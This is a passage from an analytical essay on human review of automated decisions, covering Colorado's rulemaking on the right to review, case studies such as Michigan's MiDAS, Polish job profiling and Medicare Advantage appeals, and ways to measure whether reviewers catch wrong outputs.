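Elish's cases are a nuclear accident, a plane crash and a self-driving car, and she expects operators to take the blame mostly after a well-publicised disaster. A refused lease attracts little publicity. She also describes an exception, the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Investigators traced the fault to its software, and the lawsuits were against the manufacturer, not the technicians. So the reviewer need not take the blame, and a law can help by keeping the company liable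 for the result. Supporters of a binding right can also argue that blame is most unfair when people have responsibility without control, and that authority to overturn a decision gives the reviewer some control, though not over the system's design.

### Michigan's false fraud findings

A reviewer who decides every case correctly may still leave the fault in the system. Huq calls individual review a "retail" response. He argues that if a system goes wrong because its data omit something important, the organisation should improve the data. Correcting decisions for the people who complain keeps the faulty system running and may delay fixing it.

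Michigan's experience shows how large such a fault can be. Huq describes the case in a later Psyche essay, *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do*. In October 2013 the state began using MiDAS, a new computer system for unemployment claims, and the number of claims marked as fraudulent soared. The algorithm marked 40,195 claims as fraudulent between 2013 and 2015, and an investigation later found that about 85 per cent of these findings, roughly 34,000, were false. Because Michigan law sets large penalties for unemployment fraud, the agency's revenue rose from $3 million to $69 million.

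Staff who worked with MiDAS in the same period also made fraud findings, and about 44 per cent of those were false. These findings had about half the error rate of the automated ones, although the staff may have handled different kinds of claims. Huq's description of the staff's results as not much better than flipping a coin is unfair to them, because if one claim in twenty were fraudulent, about 95 per cent of the claims picked out by coin flips would be legitimate. Even so, a procedure in which almost half of the accusations are false is a poor safeguard.

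On these figures, Huq's argument about added errors is weak. The reviewer in the invented example, given 1,000 fraud findings of which 850 were false, would correct 510 of the false ones and wrongly clear 15 people. The argument about scale is much stronger. If a review took one hour, the 34,000 false findings would take one full-time reviewer about 20 years, and she would see the same fault repeatedly. Each successful appeal would clear one claimant while the algorithm kept producing false findings against others. The agency also collected the penalties, so it had little financial reason to ask why so many people were winning their appeals.

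Huq does not report how many claimants appealed. He says the state stopped using MiDAS in 2015 but doesn't explain why. The case is therefore good evidence of how far a fault can spread, but we can conclude little from it about whether appeals failed to stop the fault.

Appeals also fail to correct mistakes that help people. In 2020 the International Baccalaureate cancelled its final exams because of the pandemic and estimated the grades of 175,000 students, partly from data about their schools. Students could not appeal against the predicted part of a grade. Huq argues that individual appeals could have made the results less fair, because wealthier families would have been more likely to use them and nobody challenges a grade that is too high. If the model favoured students at wealthy schools, appeals would have left their inflated grades in place.

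Supporters of review reply that somebody has to notice the fault first, and the people it harms often do. The error in Catherine Taylor's case surfaced because a person looked at it. Therac-25 technicians had no sign of a malfunction except reports from patients who felt pain. Huq accepts that individual reviews, alongside audits, may help reveal wider problems. But this works only if someone compares the cases. Ten tenants could each win a review by proving that an investigation had cleared them, and the company might treat these as ten separate mistakes. The records that Colorado's draft required for each review would at least let an inspector see the pattern.

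### Proof before deployment

Green would require an agency to explain in writing why an algorithm suits a decision before using one. Whether it does depends on how much individual judgment the decision needs and how reliable the algorithm is. A reliable algorithm could handle most of the decision-making where little judgment is needed. People would decide alone where the algorithm is unreliable and the decision needs a lot of judgment. In cases between these, people would decide without the algorithm unless experiments showed that it improved their decisions.

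The experiments would begin with members of the public in a laboratory, then move to the officials who would use the system. Agencies would keep monitoring the system afterwards, for example to see whether officials override it more often for one racial group. The public or an elected body would also have to approve the agency's report. Green models this on Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval to use surveillance technology.

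The tenant's company would have trouble meeting this standard. Lease renewals need judgment, so the company would have to show that leasing managers decide better with the score than without it. A small landlord can't run that experiment, though the developer might be able to. Green also designed his proposal for government, and no council approves a private company's software, so a regulator would have to take the council's place.

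Levitina, in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, is less sceptical and would keep the reviewer, but wants organisations to test human oversight continuously. She argues that the risk assessments the GDPR already requires should cover reviewers' competence and performance. Without such checks, she warns, oversight could harm the people it should protect. Her proposal would strengthen a binding right as much as replace it, because the person affected currently has no influence over the reviewer's quality.

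### Audits, group-wide correction and bans

Huq prefers mandatory audits or an ombudsman to individual lawsuits. An auditor can inspect a system's code or test how it behaves in use, and can also draw a random sample of decisions, including those nobody appealed. If an auditor examines 200 randomly chosen refusals and finds 30 wrong, the error rate among all refusals is about 15 per cent, give or take five points. Appeals can't supply that figure, because people who appeal may differ from people who don't.

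To find those 30 mistakes, however, somebody has to read 200 files and decide the right answer in each. Sceptics who doubt that reviewers can recognise a wrong output must explain why auditors can. Part of the answer is that an auditor can have more time, can read the file before seeing the score and need not work for the company. But a legislature could require the same conditions for ordinary reviews.

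An audit that finds a fault helps the people harmed only if the organisation then searches its records for everyone affected and reopens their cases without waiting for them to ask. In Michigan this would have meant checking all 40,195 fraud findings, including those against people who had paid the penalty and given up. Group-wide correction works well when everyone's case has the same fault, such as a wrong threshold. It is harder when the missing fact differs from file to file. In the tenant's case, the company would have to look for investigation letters in every file. The correction may also come too late for her, since another family could be living in the flat by the time the audit ends. An individual review with a stay could keep her in the flat.

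Green thinks no safeguard is enough for some uses of AI. He supports bans on police facial recognition, and several American jurisdictions have banned or suspended police facial recognition or predictive policing, which forecasts where crime will happen or who will commit it. Critics object to the surveillance and inequality these tools produce even when they are accurate. A perfect reviewer would still not resolve that objection, and Green fears better oversight would make the tools harder to oppose.

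Huq would reply that a ban gives the decision back to people, who may make more mistakes than the machine. Green answers that an agency that rejects an algorithm can still reform its old procedure. If Colorado banned scores for lease renewals, the tenant's leasing manager would go back to reading her record himself. The record would still list the violations that an investigation had cleared her of, and she would still need someone to read her letters.

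## The case for flexible review

Supporters of flexible review can agree that somebody should read the tenant's letters. They object to giving every refusal the same treatment, because many automated decisions matter little and follow a simple rule. If a shop refuses its credit card to anyone with a credit score below 600 and a customer's score is 580, a human reviewer applying the same rule will refuse her too, so the review costs money without changing the decision.

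Whether a review is worth its cost depends partly on the stakes. Suppose, for example, that reviewing a refused store card costs $50 and one refusal in 200 is wrong. Even if the reviewer finds every mistake and adds none, the shop spends $10,000 for each one it corrects, on a card that may have a $500 limit. Now suppose that reviewing a refused lease costs $300 and one refusal in ten is wrong. On the same assumption, the landlord spends $3,000 for each tenant who keeps her home. Qualified reviewers are also limited in number, and time a credit specialist spends on store cards can't be spent on mortgages. The argument depends on the error rate, though, and a company that never reviews its refusals won't know its error rate.

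Some decisions are also hard to review one at a time. In a hiring example from the August draft, the Colorado Department of Law describes an employer whose system picks 10 people to interview from 87 applicants. Any of the other 77 could ask for a review. The reviewer would then have to decide whether that applicant is better than one of the ten, and doing so properly may mean repeating much of the selection.

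### What the trade associations asked for

CCIA, the technology companies' trade association, made its proposals in *Automated Decision-Making Technology Rulemaking* (2026) in July, before the department had published a draft. It wanted to require notices, and the right to review that comes with them, only for decisions with a "meaningful and lasting impact". It argued that if every change of shift led to a notice, companies would have less time for people who had lost a job. Mondaq notes that the act already excludes routine operational decisions, which meets part of this concern.

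For decisions that the act covers, CCIA wanted the depth of review to vary. It proposed "proportional review mechanisms" for high-volume decisions and asked the state to confirm that companies need not offer unlimited fresh review. It also wanted the state to consider the value of the decision relative to the cost of reviewing it, and whether the person has pointed to a factual error or merely dislikes the result. The letter gave no figures for the cost of a review or how often reviews change decisions.

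CCIA also asked the state not to expect reviewers to override any particular percentage of outputs. This is reasonable, since a quota would push reviewers to reverse correct decisions. The issue also came up at the October public hearing. According to The Legal 500's *Colorado ADMT Rulemaking Hearing Highlights Key Areas Of Debate* (2026), the testimony raised the question of whether to judge a review by its independence and quality or by whether it changes the outcome.

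The US Chamber of Commerce wanted more time to comply, but Crenshaw also made several requests on its behalf that would narrow the right itself. He asked the department to:

- drop the presumption that an output influenced a decision whenever the two match
- exclude tools that only apply criteria set by people, such as an eligibility threshold
- let companies disclose the categories of data behind a score instead of the score
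- reduce the rules on human review to what the statute requires.

Crenshaw argues that the presumption "penalizes accuracy", because it treats a trained manager who independently reaches the right answer like one who copied it. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's September *Comment on Colorado ADMT* suggested looking instead for signs of real involvement, such as the authority to reject a recommendation.

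His last request has a weaker basis. He writes that the statute requires only a trained reviewer with authority to override the decision, but its definition also requires reviewers to consider primary evidence and not default to the output. The Chamber did not oppose review altogether. It wanted the duties with the greatest impact to come first if the state staged the deadlines, and it gave human review as the example.

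### Overlap with credit and insurance law

US federal law already requires lenders to explain why they refused someone credit. Landlords and employers who turn someone down because of a consumer report must say so, and the person can dispute mistakes in the report. CCIA asked Colorado to defer to these federal notices. It also wanted the state to consider whether an existing insurance appeal or loan reconsideration satisfies the duty to provide a review. At the October hearing, financial companies complained of duplicate and possibly conflicting duties, The Legal 500 reports, while consumer advocates warned against changes that would make decisions harder to understand or correct.

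The department accepted much of the argument about notices. Its August draft let a lender that refused a personal loan send one notice to satisfy both federal and state law, if the notice arrived within 30 days and explained the applicant's rights in Colorado. The adopted rules also let creditors use federal notices that meet the state's requirements, according to National Law Review.

The argument is less convincing for the review itself, because a notice explains a refusal but doesn't require anyone to reconsider it. An insurance appeal may serve the same purpose as a Colorado review if the person hearing it reads the evidence and can overturn the decision. Requiring a second review would then add little.

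### The "commercially reasonable" test

As a compromise, Colorado gave people a right to review "to the extent commercially reasonable". The act does not define the phrase, as ColoradoBiz points out, and left it to the Attorney General to clarify the right in rules. The word "extent" allows for a smaller review when a full one would not be commercially reasonable. The test also gives small businesses some of the relief an exemption would. The act has no small-business exemption and covers nonprofits too, according to Zweifel-Keegan.

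The August draft listed seven factors to weigh together, none of which was decisive alone. The table applies them to a refused store card and the tenant's lease.

| Factor | Store card | Tenant's lease |
|---|---|---|
| Type of review required | A check that the system worked | A reading of the investigation letters |
| Magnitude of harm | Usually small | Loss of a home |
| Reversibility | The customer can apply again | Hard to reverse once someone else moves in |
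| Value of reviewing the evidence | Low if the score alone decides | High, because the letters contradict the record |
| Deployer's size and capacity | Favours review at a large chain | May limit review by a small landlord |
| Marginal cost and technical feasibility | Low for a routine check | Low for reading a few letters |
| Availability of qualified reviewers | Good if the card's lender has credit staff | Poor if the landlord has no second manager |

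Several of these factors, including harm, reversibility, size and feasibility, match CCIA's July list. The department did not list the volume of decisions or the existence of another appeal. It also did not ask separately whether the person had identified a factual error, although that would affect how useful it is to review the evidence.

A company that considers a review commercially unreasonable has to prove it with specific evidence. Records of the staff time and cost involved might be enough, but presumably not a general complaint that reviews are expensive.

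When a decision caused a "severe and irreversible denial of a basic human need", the draft presumed that review was reasonable. The company could rebut this presumption only by showing that review was technically or financially impossible or could not change the outcome.

The department applied this presumption to the tenant because she was losing her housing, without asking whether the loss was irreversible. A landlord might dispute that if she could rent somewhere else. In the second version of her case, where the data are correct but the score makes no sense, the department said that anyone claiming an audit of the system was unreasonable would face a "particularly high burden". An audit could cost far more than reading a few letters, so the department was willing to impose real expense when someone's home was at stake.

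### Where the store-card review stops

The store card is the draft's clearest example of a shallow review. The customer applies at the checkout, and the reviewer can end the review after confirming that the system worked and that the customer's score was below the threshold, without looking at the underlying evidence.

This is sensible if the score is right and the threshold is the shop's only test, because the customer's payslips could not change the result. She can probably also pay another way.

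But the statute requires a reviewer to consider relevant primary evidence. The department could answer that no other evidence is relevant when the decision depends only on the score. That reading, though, would let a company limit what its reviewers must consider by writing a narrower rule.

The check would also miss a score that is low because the customer's credit file contains another person's debts, since the system would have worked as designed. She could have the debts corrected, and the draft allowed her to then ask the shop to run the decision again with the new data. She could not ask the shop to correct the score itself because, as Zweifel-Keegan explains, Colorado's right to correction does not cover scores.

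The bigger problem is the department's reason for stopping, which was only that the system had "functioned as expected". The department did not apply the seven factors or mention that a store card is a minor loss. A landlord who refuses everyone below a certain credit score could give the same reason, though the applicant loses a home. The example would be easier to defend if the department had tied the shallow review to the low stakes.

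Crenshaw's proposal to exclude threshold tools would go further. If the shop's system only compared a score with a cut-off, the customer would lose even the check that the system had worked.

### The test after October

The October draft kept the seven factors and the presumption, according to Mondaq. It gave food, shelter and required medical care as examples of basic needs. It also let a company hire a qualified reviewer from outside, which made it harder for the company to claim that none was available.

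Another October change, which Crenshaw welcomed, may help companies with fixed thresholds. A company could cite its consistent use of a threshold as evidence that the system's output did not materially influence the decision. A shop with one cut-off for everybody might therefore argue that the act doesn't cover its refusals, so the question of how much review is reasonable would never arise.

The rules adopted in November still use the test. The factors include harm to the consumer, the cost of review, technical feasibility and the availability of qualified staff, according to National Law Review.

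### Could the exception swallow the right?

The company that refused someone is also the first to decide whether a review is worth the money. In July, EPIC (2026) and two other consumer groups asked the department to close some of the "loopholes" in the act's text. A clause that lets companies argue that a review would cost too much is an obvious place for a loophole.

The burden of proof helps only if someone asks for the proof, and only the Attorney General can enforce the act. *Colorado’s New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (2026), from the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, warns employers not to treat the 60 days they usually get to fix a violation as a reason to delay. But a landlord could still refuse a review and carry it out only after receiving the Attorney General's notice, by which time the tenant may have moved.

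The presumption in favour of review also covers less than it seems to. The act leaves out most public benefits and medical treatment, so the presumption matters mainly in private housing. Someone refused a job or a mortgage has to rely on the seven factors.

Even in housing, a company can rebut the presumption by showing that review could not change the outcome. To show this convincingly, it would often have to look at the evidence, which is most of the work of a review. A company might instead argue that its own fixed rule dictates the outcome. The August draft did not address this argument, but the department should reject it because the statute requires a reviewer who can override the decision.

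Supporters of flexibility answer that the stakes should determine how thorough a review is, but not whether it happens. The store-card customer would then always get a check of her data and the system, and the tenant would get a fresh review. This is a better reading of "to the extent" than one that lets companies refuse a review outright, although the adopted rules were clearly written with the expectation that some would.

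Stakes alone are not a good enough guide to how closely a decision should be reviewed. A customer refused a store card may have a letter proving that the shop confused her with somebody else, and reading it takes five minutes. CCIA distinguishes between a specific error and simple disagreement, and pointing to a specific error would be a useful reason to look more closely at a minor case. It would be less fair to refuse review because a person hasn't identified an error, since she can do so only if the company has told her enough about the decision.

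### Changes in the UK and the EU

British and European lawmakers have approached flexibility differently. They have concentrated on when a company may leave a decision entirely to a machine.

Under the UK's old version of Article 22 of the GDPR, a company could make a fully automated decision with serious effects only if a contract required it, a law authorised it or the person explicitly consented. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which became law that June, removed this restriction in February 2026 for most decisions that don't use sensitive data, such as health records. The government promoted the act as a way to support economic growth and improve public services. Companies must still tell people about these decisions and let them respond, contest the result and obtain human intervention.

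In November 2025 the European Commission proposed that a company could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. Data protection authorities have read "necessary" more strictly. The Commission said the change would give companies legal certainty. The proposal still needs the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states' governments, and it would keep the right to human intervention in Article 22(3).

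Neither change removes the later review. But if companies use their new freedom, more people will have no human consider their case until they ask for a review.

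## Whether reviewers with authority use it

A later review helps only if the reviewer is willing to disagree with the first decision. Staff in several countries have seldom used their formal power to change a computer's result, but American health insurers reverse most of the denials that patients appeal. The first finding is about override rates, which measure how often staff depart from a system's output, usually while making the original decision, while the second is about overturn rates, which measure how often a later review changes a decision in the person's favour.

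### Job centres, prisons and police stations

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used a program that sorted unemployed people into three profiles. As Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska explain in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, it scored each person on 24 questions, eight answered from existing records and 16 by a counsellor after an interview. About a third of people were placed in the third profile, which closed off most forms of help, and they had no right of appeal. Counsellors could change the profile the program assigned but did so in only 0.58 per cent of cases.

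Many counsellors knew they could override a profile, since 49.3 per cent had done so at least once. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* cites an official evaluation in which 44 per cent of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80 per cent wanted the system changed. The low override rate is therefore poor evidence that staff thought the profiles were right.

The override statistics also understate how much influence counsellors had, because they don't capture how counsellors chose the answers they entered. Staff who choose the answers have less need to change the result. The program listed 22 possible reasons why someone might struggle to find work, but homelessness wasn't one of them, so one counsellor ticked "too much competition" for homeless people. Unemployed people couldn't see which answers their counsellor had ticked.

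Prisons in Catalonia have used a program called RisCanvi since 2009 to estimate risks such as whether a prisoner will reoffend. Staff enter risk factors, the program rates the risk, and about a hundred "validators" confirm or change the rating. Roughly eleven years after the program was introduced, Jordi Camps, a Catalan justice official, said in AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* that the validators' rating matched the program's "in 95% of cases, if not more".

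The data firm Dribia has since audited the algorithm. Its *Informe Tiresias* (2024) reports that the full version of RisCanvi had given a low or medium rating to 72 per cent of the released prisoners who went on to commit a violent offence, and a high rating to about 10 per cent of those who did not. The justice department defends the tool and told the newspaper Ara that its success rate is between 75 and 80 per cent. Dribia calculated the error rates from the algorithm's results alone, so they don't show whether validators caught any of the missed cases. But because few prisoners reoffend, a validator who accepted every low rating would usually be right.

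Spanish police use a program called VioGén to estimate the risk that someone who reports domestic violence will be attacked again. An outside audit in 2022 found that officers followed the program's recommendation in 95 per cent of cases, according to *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions. The figure predates VioGén 2, the new version Spain introduced in 2025.

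The Human Rights Research Center, citing a New York Times investigation, reports that at least 55 of 247 women killed after a VioGén assessment had been rated at negligible or low risk. To judge whether the officers should have known better, someone would have to read the 55 files and look for warning signs that the program missed and the officers could have seen.

### Reviews in name only

Staff can read every file and still agree with a system almost every time. Two cases that became public in 2023 are more revealing than agreement rates because they concern what reviewers did.

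In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on a complaint by drivers whose accounts Uber had closed on suspicion of fraud. Uber argued that its risk staff had made the decisions. The court found too little evidence of real human involvement and considered the staff's role little more than symbolic, so it treated the closures as fully automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR.

The Uber ruling is consistent with the European guidelines on token involvement, but courts and companies still have no complete test of what counts as enough human involvement. The Dutch data protection authority acknowledged this in *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), almost two years after the ruling.

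The other case concerns Cigna, an American health insurer. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in March 2023 that a Cigna program compared each patient's diagnosis with the tests the company accepted for it and flagged mismatches. Company doctors then signed the denials in batches. Over two months in 2022 they denied more than 300,000 payment requests, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

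Cigna replied that the program speeds up payment for routine, low-cost procedures and doesn't stop anyone getting care, because the check happens after treatment. Even so, a patient who has already had the test may still get the bill. Cigna could also argue that a mismatch between two codes leaves a doctor little to judge, as with the store card and its fixed threshold. If so, the doctor's signature adds nothing, and the company shouldn't present it as a medical review.

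### Medicare Advantage appeals

Appeals in Medicare Advantage, the private plans within the American public health insurance for older and disabled people, give a very different picture. These plans often require approval before a treatment. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) draws on figures that insurers have to send to the government:

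- Insurers decided 52.8 million requests in 2024 and refused 4.1 million of them (7.7 per cent) in full or in part.
- Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5 per cent of the refusals.
- Insurers reversed 80.7 per cent of the refusals that reached them on appeal, in full or in part.

Insurers use AI to review some requests, but these totals don't separate refusals that involved AI from the rest. They are evidence about what happens when people appeal, but they don't measure how accurate AI is.

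About 470,000 appeals led to roughly 380,000 reversals, an overturn rate of 80.7 per cent, but those reversals were only 9 per cent of all the insurers' refusals. Nobody knows how many of the some 3.6 million unchallenged refusals were wrong. The overturn rate on appeal can't simply be applied to them, because people who appeal probably have stronger cases on average.

An insurer could even have a high overturn rate because it refuses too readily. Suppose it wrongly refuses 100 treatments, 12 patients appeal and it reverses all 12 refusals. Its overturn rate is 100 per cent, but 88 patients still have a wrong refusal. According to ProPublica, Cigna estimated that only about 5 per cent of patients would appeal against denials from its program.

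### Why the rates are so far apart

Much of the gap comes from which cases reviewers see. Polish counsellors handled everyone who came in, including people whose profile nobody would dispute, while Medicare Advantage reviewers see only refusals that a patient or doctor chose to contest. If we use a similar denominator and divide the 380,000 reversals by all 52.8 million Medicare Advantage decisions, we get 0.7 per cent, close to Poland's 0.58 per cent. The comparison is rough, because Polish counsellors could change a profile in either direction and the Medicare figure counts only changes in the patient's favour.

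But selection can't be the whole explanation. If people appealed only their strongest cases, the insurers with the lowest appeal rates should have the highest overturn rates. Kaiser had the lowest appeal rate, 1.6 per cent of refusals, and also the lowest overturn rate, 51 per cent. Kaiser is unusual because it generally runs its own hospitals, so its doctors and insurance staff may disagree less in the first place. Centene reversed 95.5 per cent of appealed refusals and had one of the highest refusal rates, which may mean it refuses too much at first.

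New evidence can also lead a reviewer to overturn a decision. KFF notes that the first request may have lacked documents that the insurer needed. A doctor who sends in the missing scan can win an appeal even if the insurer's first answer was reasonable given what it had. Similarly, the tenant's letters give the reviewer a reason to depart from the score, which the leasing manager didn't have. A counsellor with only the program's questions and a short interview had much less information.

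The reviewer's position also matters. The US Department of Labor's rules for employer health plans require an appeal that gives no deference to the first decision. The person who decides the appeal cannot be the one who made the first decision, or that person's subordinate, and must consider everything the patient submits, including documents nobody saw the first time. These rules require the fresh review that Colorado's draft only partly described, and they don't limit it with the words "whenever feasible".

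Medicare Advantage has separate rules, so the 80.7 per cent figure doesn't measure the effect of the no-deference rule. Its plans must also give the appeal to someone who took no part in the refusal, and a dispute about medical need must go to a doctor with suitable expertise. If the insurer upholds any part of the refusal, it must send the case to an outside reviewer. An insurer that expects to lose at the outside review has a reason to reverse the refusal itself, and Polish job centres had no such reason.

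Appeals succeed less often than this in traditional Medicare, which the government runs directly. Patients and providers appealed 6.4 per cent of refusals there in 2022 and won 28.7 per cent of those appeals. The success rate ranged from 22 per cent for certain hospital outpatient services to 64 per cent for medical equipment. Traditional Medicare requires prior approval for far fewer services, so this isn't a fair comparison of public and private insurers. But it does show that letting people choose which cases to appeal doesn't by itself produce a success rate of 80 per cent.

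### What makes reviewers reluctant

Poland's counsellors had strong practical reasons to leave the profile unchanged. To change it, they had to type a justification that the ministry could check, but they could accept it without explanation. They also saw an on-screen warning that the system registered every change. In December 2014 the average interview took 5.2 minutes, so spending another five minutes on a justification would have almost doubled the time for that person. Each counsellor was responsible for an average of 234 unemployed people that year.

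Colorado's August draft avoided this imbalance by requiring reviewers to justify every decision in writing, whether they agreed with the score or overturned it. Reviewers might use stock paragraphs for refusals, but they could no longer agree with the score without doing any work.

Fear of blame has a similar effect. *El Estado algorítmico y la abdicación del criterio humano* (Martínez Cristóbal, 2026) compares two Spanish officials who each grant leave to a prisoner who then commits a crime. If the official overrode a risk score, people blame her for ignoring an official calculation. If she followed a low score, people blame the protocol. Elish worries about the reverse, that the person nearest the machine takes the blame for its failure. Both can happen, but an official who expects to avoid blame by following the score has little reason to depart from it. Martínez Cristóbal argues mainly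 from legal and sociological literature, so he explains how the pressure could work but doesn't measure how many decisions it changes.

Managers can also stop staff from using a power that the rules give them. The EDPS reports that some local managers in Poland discouraged or prohibited changes to profiles because they feared scrutiny from above. Its paper also describes Robodebt, an Australian system that operated from 2016 to 2019 and compared welfare recipients' tax records with the income they had reported. Staff were supposed to check the resulting debt notices, but many sent them out without a proper review because their targets rewarded the number of notices, not their accuracy. Staff already had the authority to stop a notice, so a clause granting it would have changed nothing. A rule against volume targets might have made a difference, but it is unclear whether Colorado's ban on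 "steering" reviewers covers such targets.

A reviewer who reports to the first decision-maker faces pressure even if nobody sets a target. If the tenant's leasing manager decides his assistant's pay, the assistant has a reason to uphold the manager's refusal. The Department of Labor's ban on review by subordinates removes this problem, but a reviewer may still feel loyal to a colleague. None of the figures from Poland, Spain or Medicare isolates this effect, so the case for the ban rests more on common sense than on measurement.

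Software can block an override as well. The EDPS warns that many systems favour the automated result over manual input and that reviewers may lack a usable way to intervene. Mary Louis's management company claimed it "cannot override" its tenant score. Dribia found that RisCanvi's software had no documentation and that any query or change depended on one consultant at an outside supplier. A validator can still change one prisoner's rating, but a prison that notices the same mistake in many files has to wait for that consultant to change the software.

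These explanations put less weight on how people think than research on automation bias does. *How Context Matters*, a study of the Polish program, argues that earlier work concentrated on people's mental limits and neglected their circumstances. It found that policy, the organisation, professional norms and the technology all shaped how staff supervised the system. If that is right, the same counsellor might override the system much more often in an office that gave her time and didn't treat every change as suspicious.

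### The overturn rate as a measure

A regulator who sees that a company reverses 5 per cent of its refusals on review can't tell from that figure alone whether the rate is good. It depends on three things the regulator can't see: how many refusals were wrong, how many of those the reviewer caught, and how many correct refusals the reviewer reversed by mistake.

In the table, three invented reviewers each examine 2,000 refusals and reverse 100 of them.

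| Reviewer | Wrong refusals before review | Wrong refusals reversed | Correct refusals reversed | Wrong decisions after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, with an accurate system | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Passive, with a poor system | 1,000 | 100 | 0 | 900 |
| Random, with an accurate system | 100 | 5 | 95 | 190 |

All three reviewers have an overturn rate of 5 per cent. The careful reviewer corrects every mistake, the passive one leaves 900 people with a wrong refusal, and the random one almost doubles the number of wrong decisions. A high rate is just as ambiguous. An insurer that reverses 80 per cent of appealed refusals may be making poor first decisions, deciding without all the documents, or giving way to anyone who complains.

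In practice, reversals aren't proof of good judgment either. *Risk Assessment Overrides* examined corrections officers in the United States who replaced a risk score's classification with their own, and found no improvement in prediction. This agrees with the probation studies Huq cites. Those officers were predicting behaviour, though, which is harder than reading a letter that says an investigation cleared a tenant.

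Colorado's August draft counted a full reversal as a sign of a meaningful review, and how much weight to give outcomes was still undecided at the October hearing, according to The Legal 500.

Even one reversal proves that a reviewer isn't entirely passive, but it doesn't prove that they judge cases on their merits. The reviewer in the table who decides at random also reverses refusals, and so does a company that gives in to its most persistent customers.

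A regulator can learn very little from an upheld refusal about whether the reviewer was careful or passive. If 5 per cent of refusals are wrong, a perfect reviewer upholds 95 per cent of them and a passive reviewer upholds all of them. The regulator would need dozens of cases to see the difference, and would also have to know the true error rate. The department would do better to use reversals only as evidence that the reviewer had the power to change the result, and to judge the quality of the review another way.

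### Planted errors and blind second decisions

Airports test baggage screeners by adding images of fictional threats to X-ray pictures at unpredictable moments. The EDPS suggests that organisations could use the same method to keep the people who oversee automated decisions alert. It would also measure how well they do the job.

Suppose a large property company mixes files about invented tenants into its reviewers' normal work. In 60 of them the refusal is wrong, and the reviewers reverse 45, or 75 per cent. In another 100 the refusal is correct, and they reverse 8 per cent. The company can then estimate how many of its real refusals are wrong. Let *r* be the overturn rate in real reviews, *d* the share of wrong refusals that reviewers reverse, *f* the share of correct refusals they reverse, and *e* the share of reviewed refusals that are wrong. Then:

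*r* = *e* × *d* + (1 − *e*) × *f*, so *e* = (*r* − *f*) / (*d* − *f*).

If the company's real overturn rate is 12 per cent, *e* is 0.04 divided by 0.67, or about 6 per cent. In 100 real reviews there would be about six wrong refusals, and the reviewers would catch four or five of them. They would also reverse seven or eight correct refusals, so more than half of their reversals would be mistakes, even though a 12 per cent rate might have suggested that they were exercising sound, independent judgement.

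Tests of this size give only a rough answer. With 100 correct files, the true value of *f* could easily be 3 per cent or 13 per cent instead of 8. At 3 per cent the estimate of *e* doubles to about 12 per cent, and at 13 per cent it becomes negative, which is impossible. The planted files must also resemble real ones. If every invented tenant's file has a letter on the first page that clears her, the reviewers will look better than they are.

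A company can also have a second person decide a sample of real cases again without knowing the score or either earlier decision. The EDPS describes a version where two people assess the same case independently. The most useful cases to sample are refusals that the first reviewer upheld. If the second person would also refuse 97 of 100, the system is probably accurate and the first reviewer has had little to correct. If the second person would renew the lease in 30, the first reviewer may well be passive, and somebody should read those 30 files closely.

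Two people can still make the same mistake. If the letters from the investigation never reached the tenant's file, both will see violations and refuse her. The second person may also be more lenient, so a disagreement is a reason to look further but doesn't settle who was right. Planted files avoid this problem because the company knows the correct answer in advance, but only a sample of real cases can show how the system treats real tenants. A company needs both methods to tell whether its reviewers are passive or its system is accurate.

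Poland could have run such a test with the thousands of interviews its job centres held, but a landlord who refuses three renewals a year has too few cases. For small companies, a regulator or the developer of the score would have to pool cases from many landlords. The results would then describe reviewers in general, not the person who reads a particular tenant's letters.

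## Whether reviewers can tell wrong outputs from right ones

The hypothetical reviewer who illustrated Huq's argument reversed 60 per cent of wrong refusals and 10 per cent of correct ones, which increased the number of wrong decisions when 100 of 1,000 refusals were wrong. If 150 are wrong, reviewers with the same rates correct 90 of them but also reverse 85 of the 850 correct refusals, so the number of wrong decisions falls only to 145. Better reviewers, who reverse 85 per cent of wrong refusals and 5 per cent of correct ones, would leave 65 wrong decisions.

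The first group achieves so little because it has far more correct refusals to get wrong. With *d* and *f* again as the shares of wrong and correct refusals that reviewers reverse, review reduces the number of wrong decisions only if:

*d* / *f* > correct refusals / wrong refusals.

In this example the right-hand side is 850/150, or about 5.7. The first group's ratio of 6 barely exceeds that, and the better group's is 17. If the company improved its system until only 50 in 1,000 refusals were wrong, reviewers would need a ratio above 19, and even the better group would add slightly more mistakes than it removed.

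If a wrong refusal does *w* times as much harm as a wrong approval, reviewers need a ratio *w* times smaller. For a lease, suppose that wrongly refusing a tenant is three times as bad as wrongly keeping one. The first group then needs a ratio of only 1.9. If each wrong approval counts as one unit of harm, the total falls from 450 (150 × 3) to 265 (60 × 3 + 85), although the number of wrong decisions hardly changes. A landlord and a tenant would choose different values of *w*, and a legislature that creates a right to review has in effect chosen a high one.

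Reviewers who can't tell wrong refusals from correct ones reverse both at the same rate, so the ratio of the two rates is 1. Telling them to be more sceptical of the system raises both rates together, so it doesn't help them tell the difference. An experiment therefore has to measure both rates to show how well people check a machine's decisions.

### Doctors and language models

We can work out both from a recent medical experiment. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries to answer 16 multiple-choice questions each. The physicians first answered alone, then saw an answer from CORA, a language-model tool that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites what it finds. They rated whether each citation supported CORA's answer, and could then change their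 own.

After seeing CORA's answers, the physicians corrected 110 of their own wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones, raising their accuracy from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. The study's counts also allow an estimate of CORA's accuracy without the physicians.

| Who answered | Wrong answers out of 736 |
|---|---|
| Physicians alone | 215 |
| Physicians after seeing CORA's answer | 128 |
| CORA alone | 92 |

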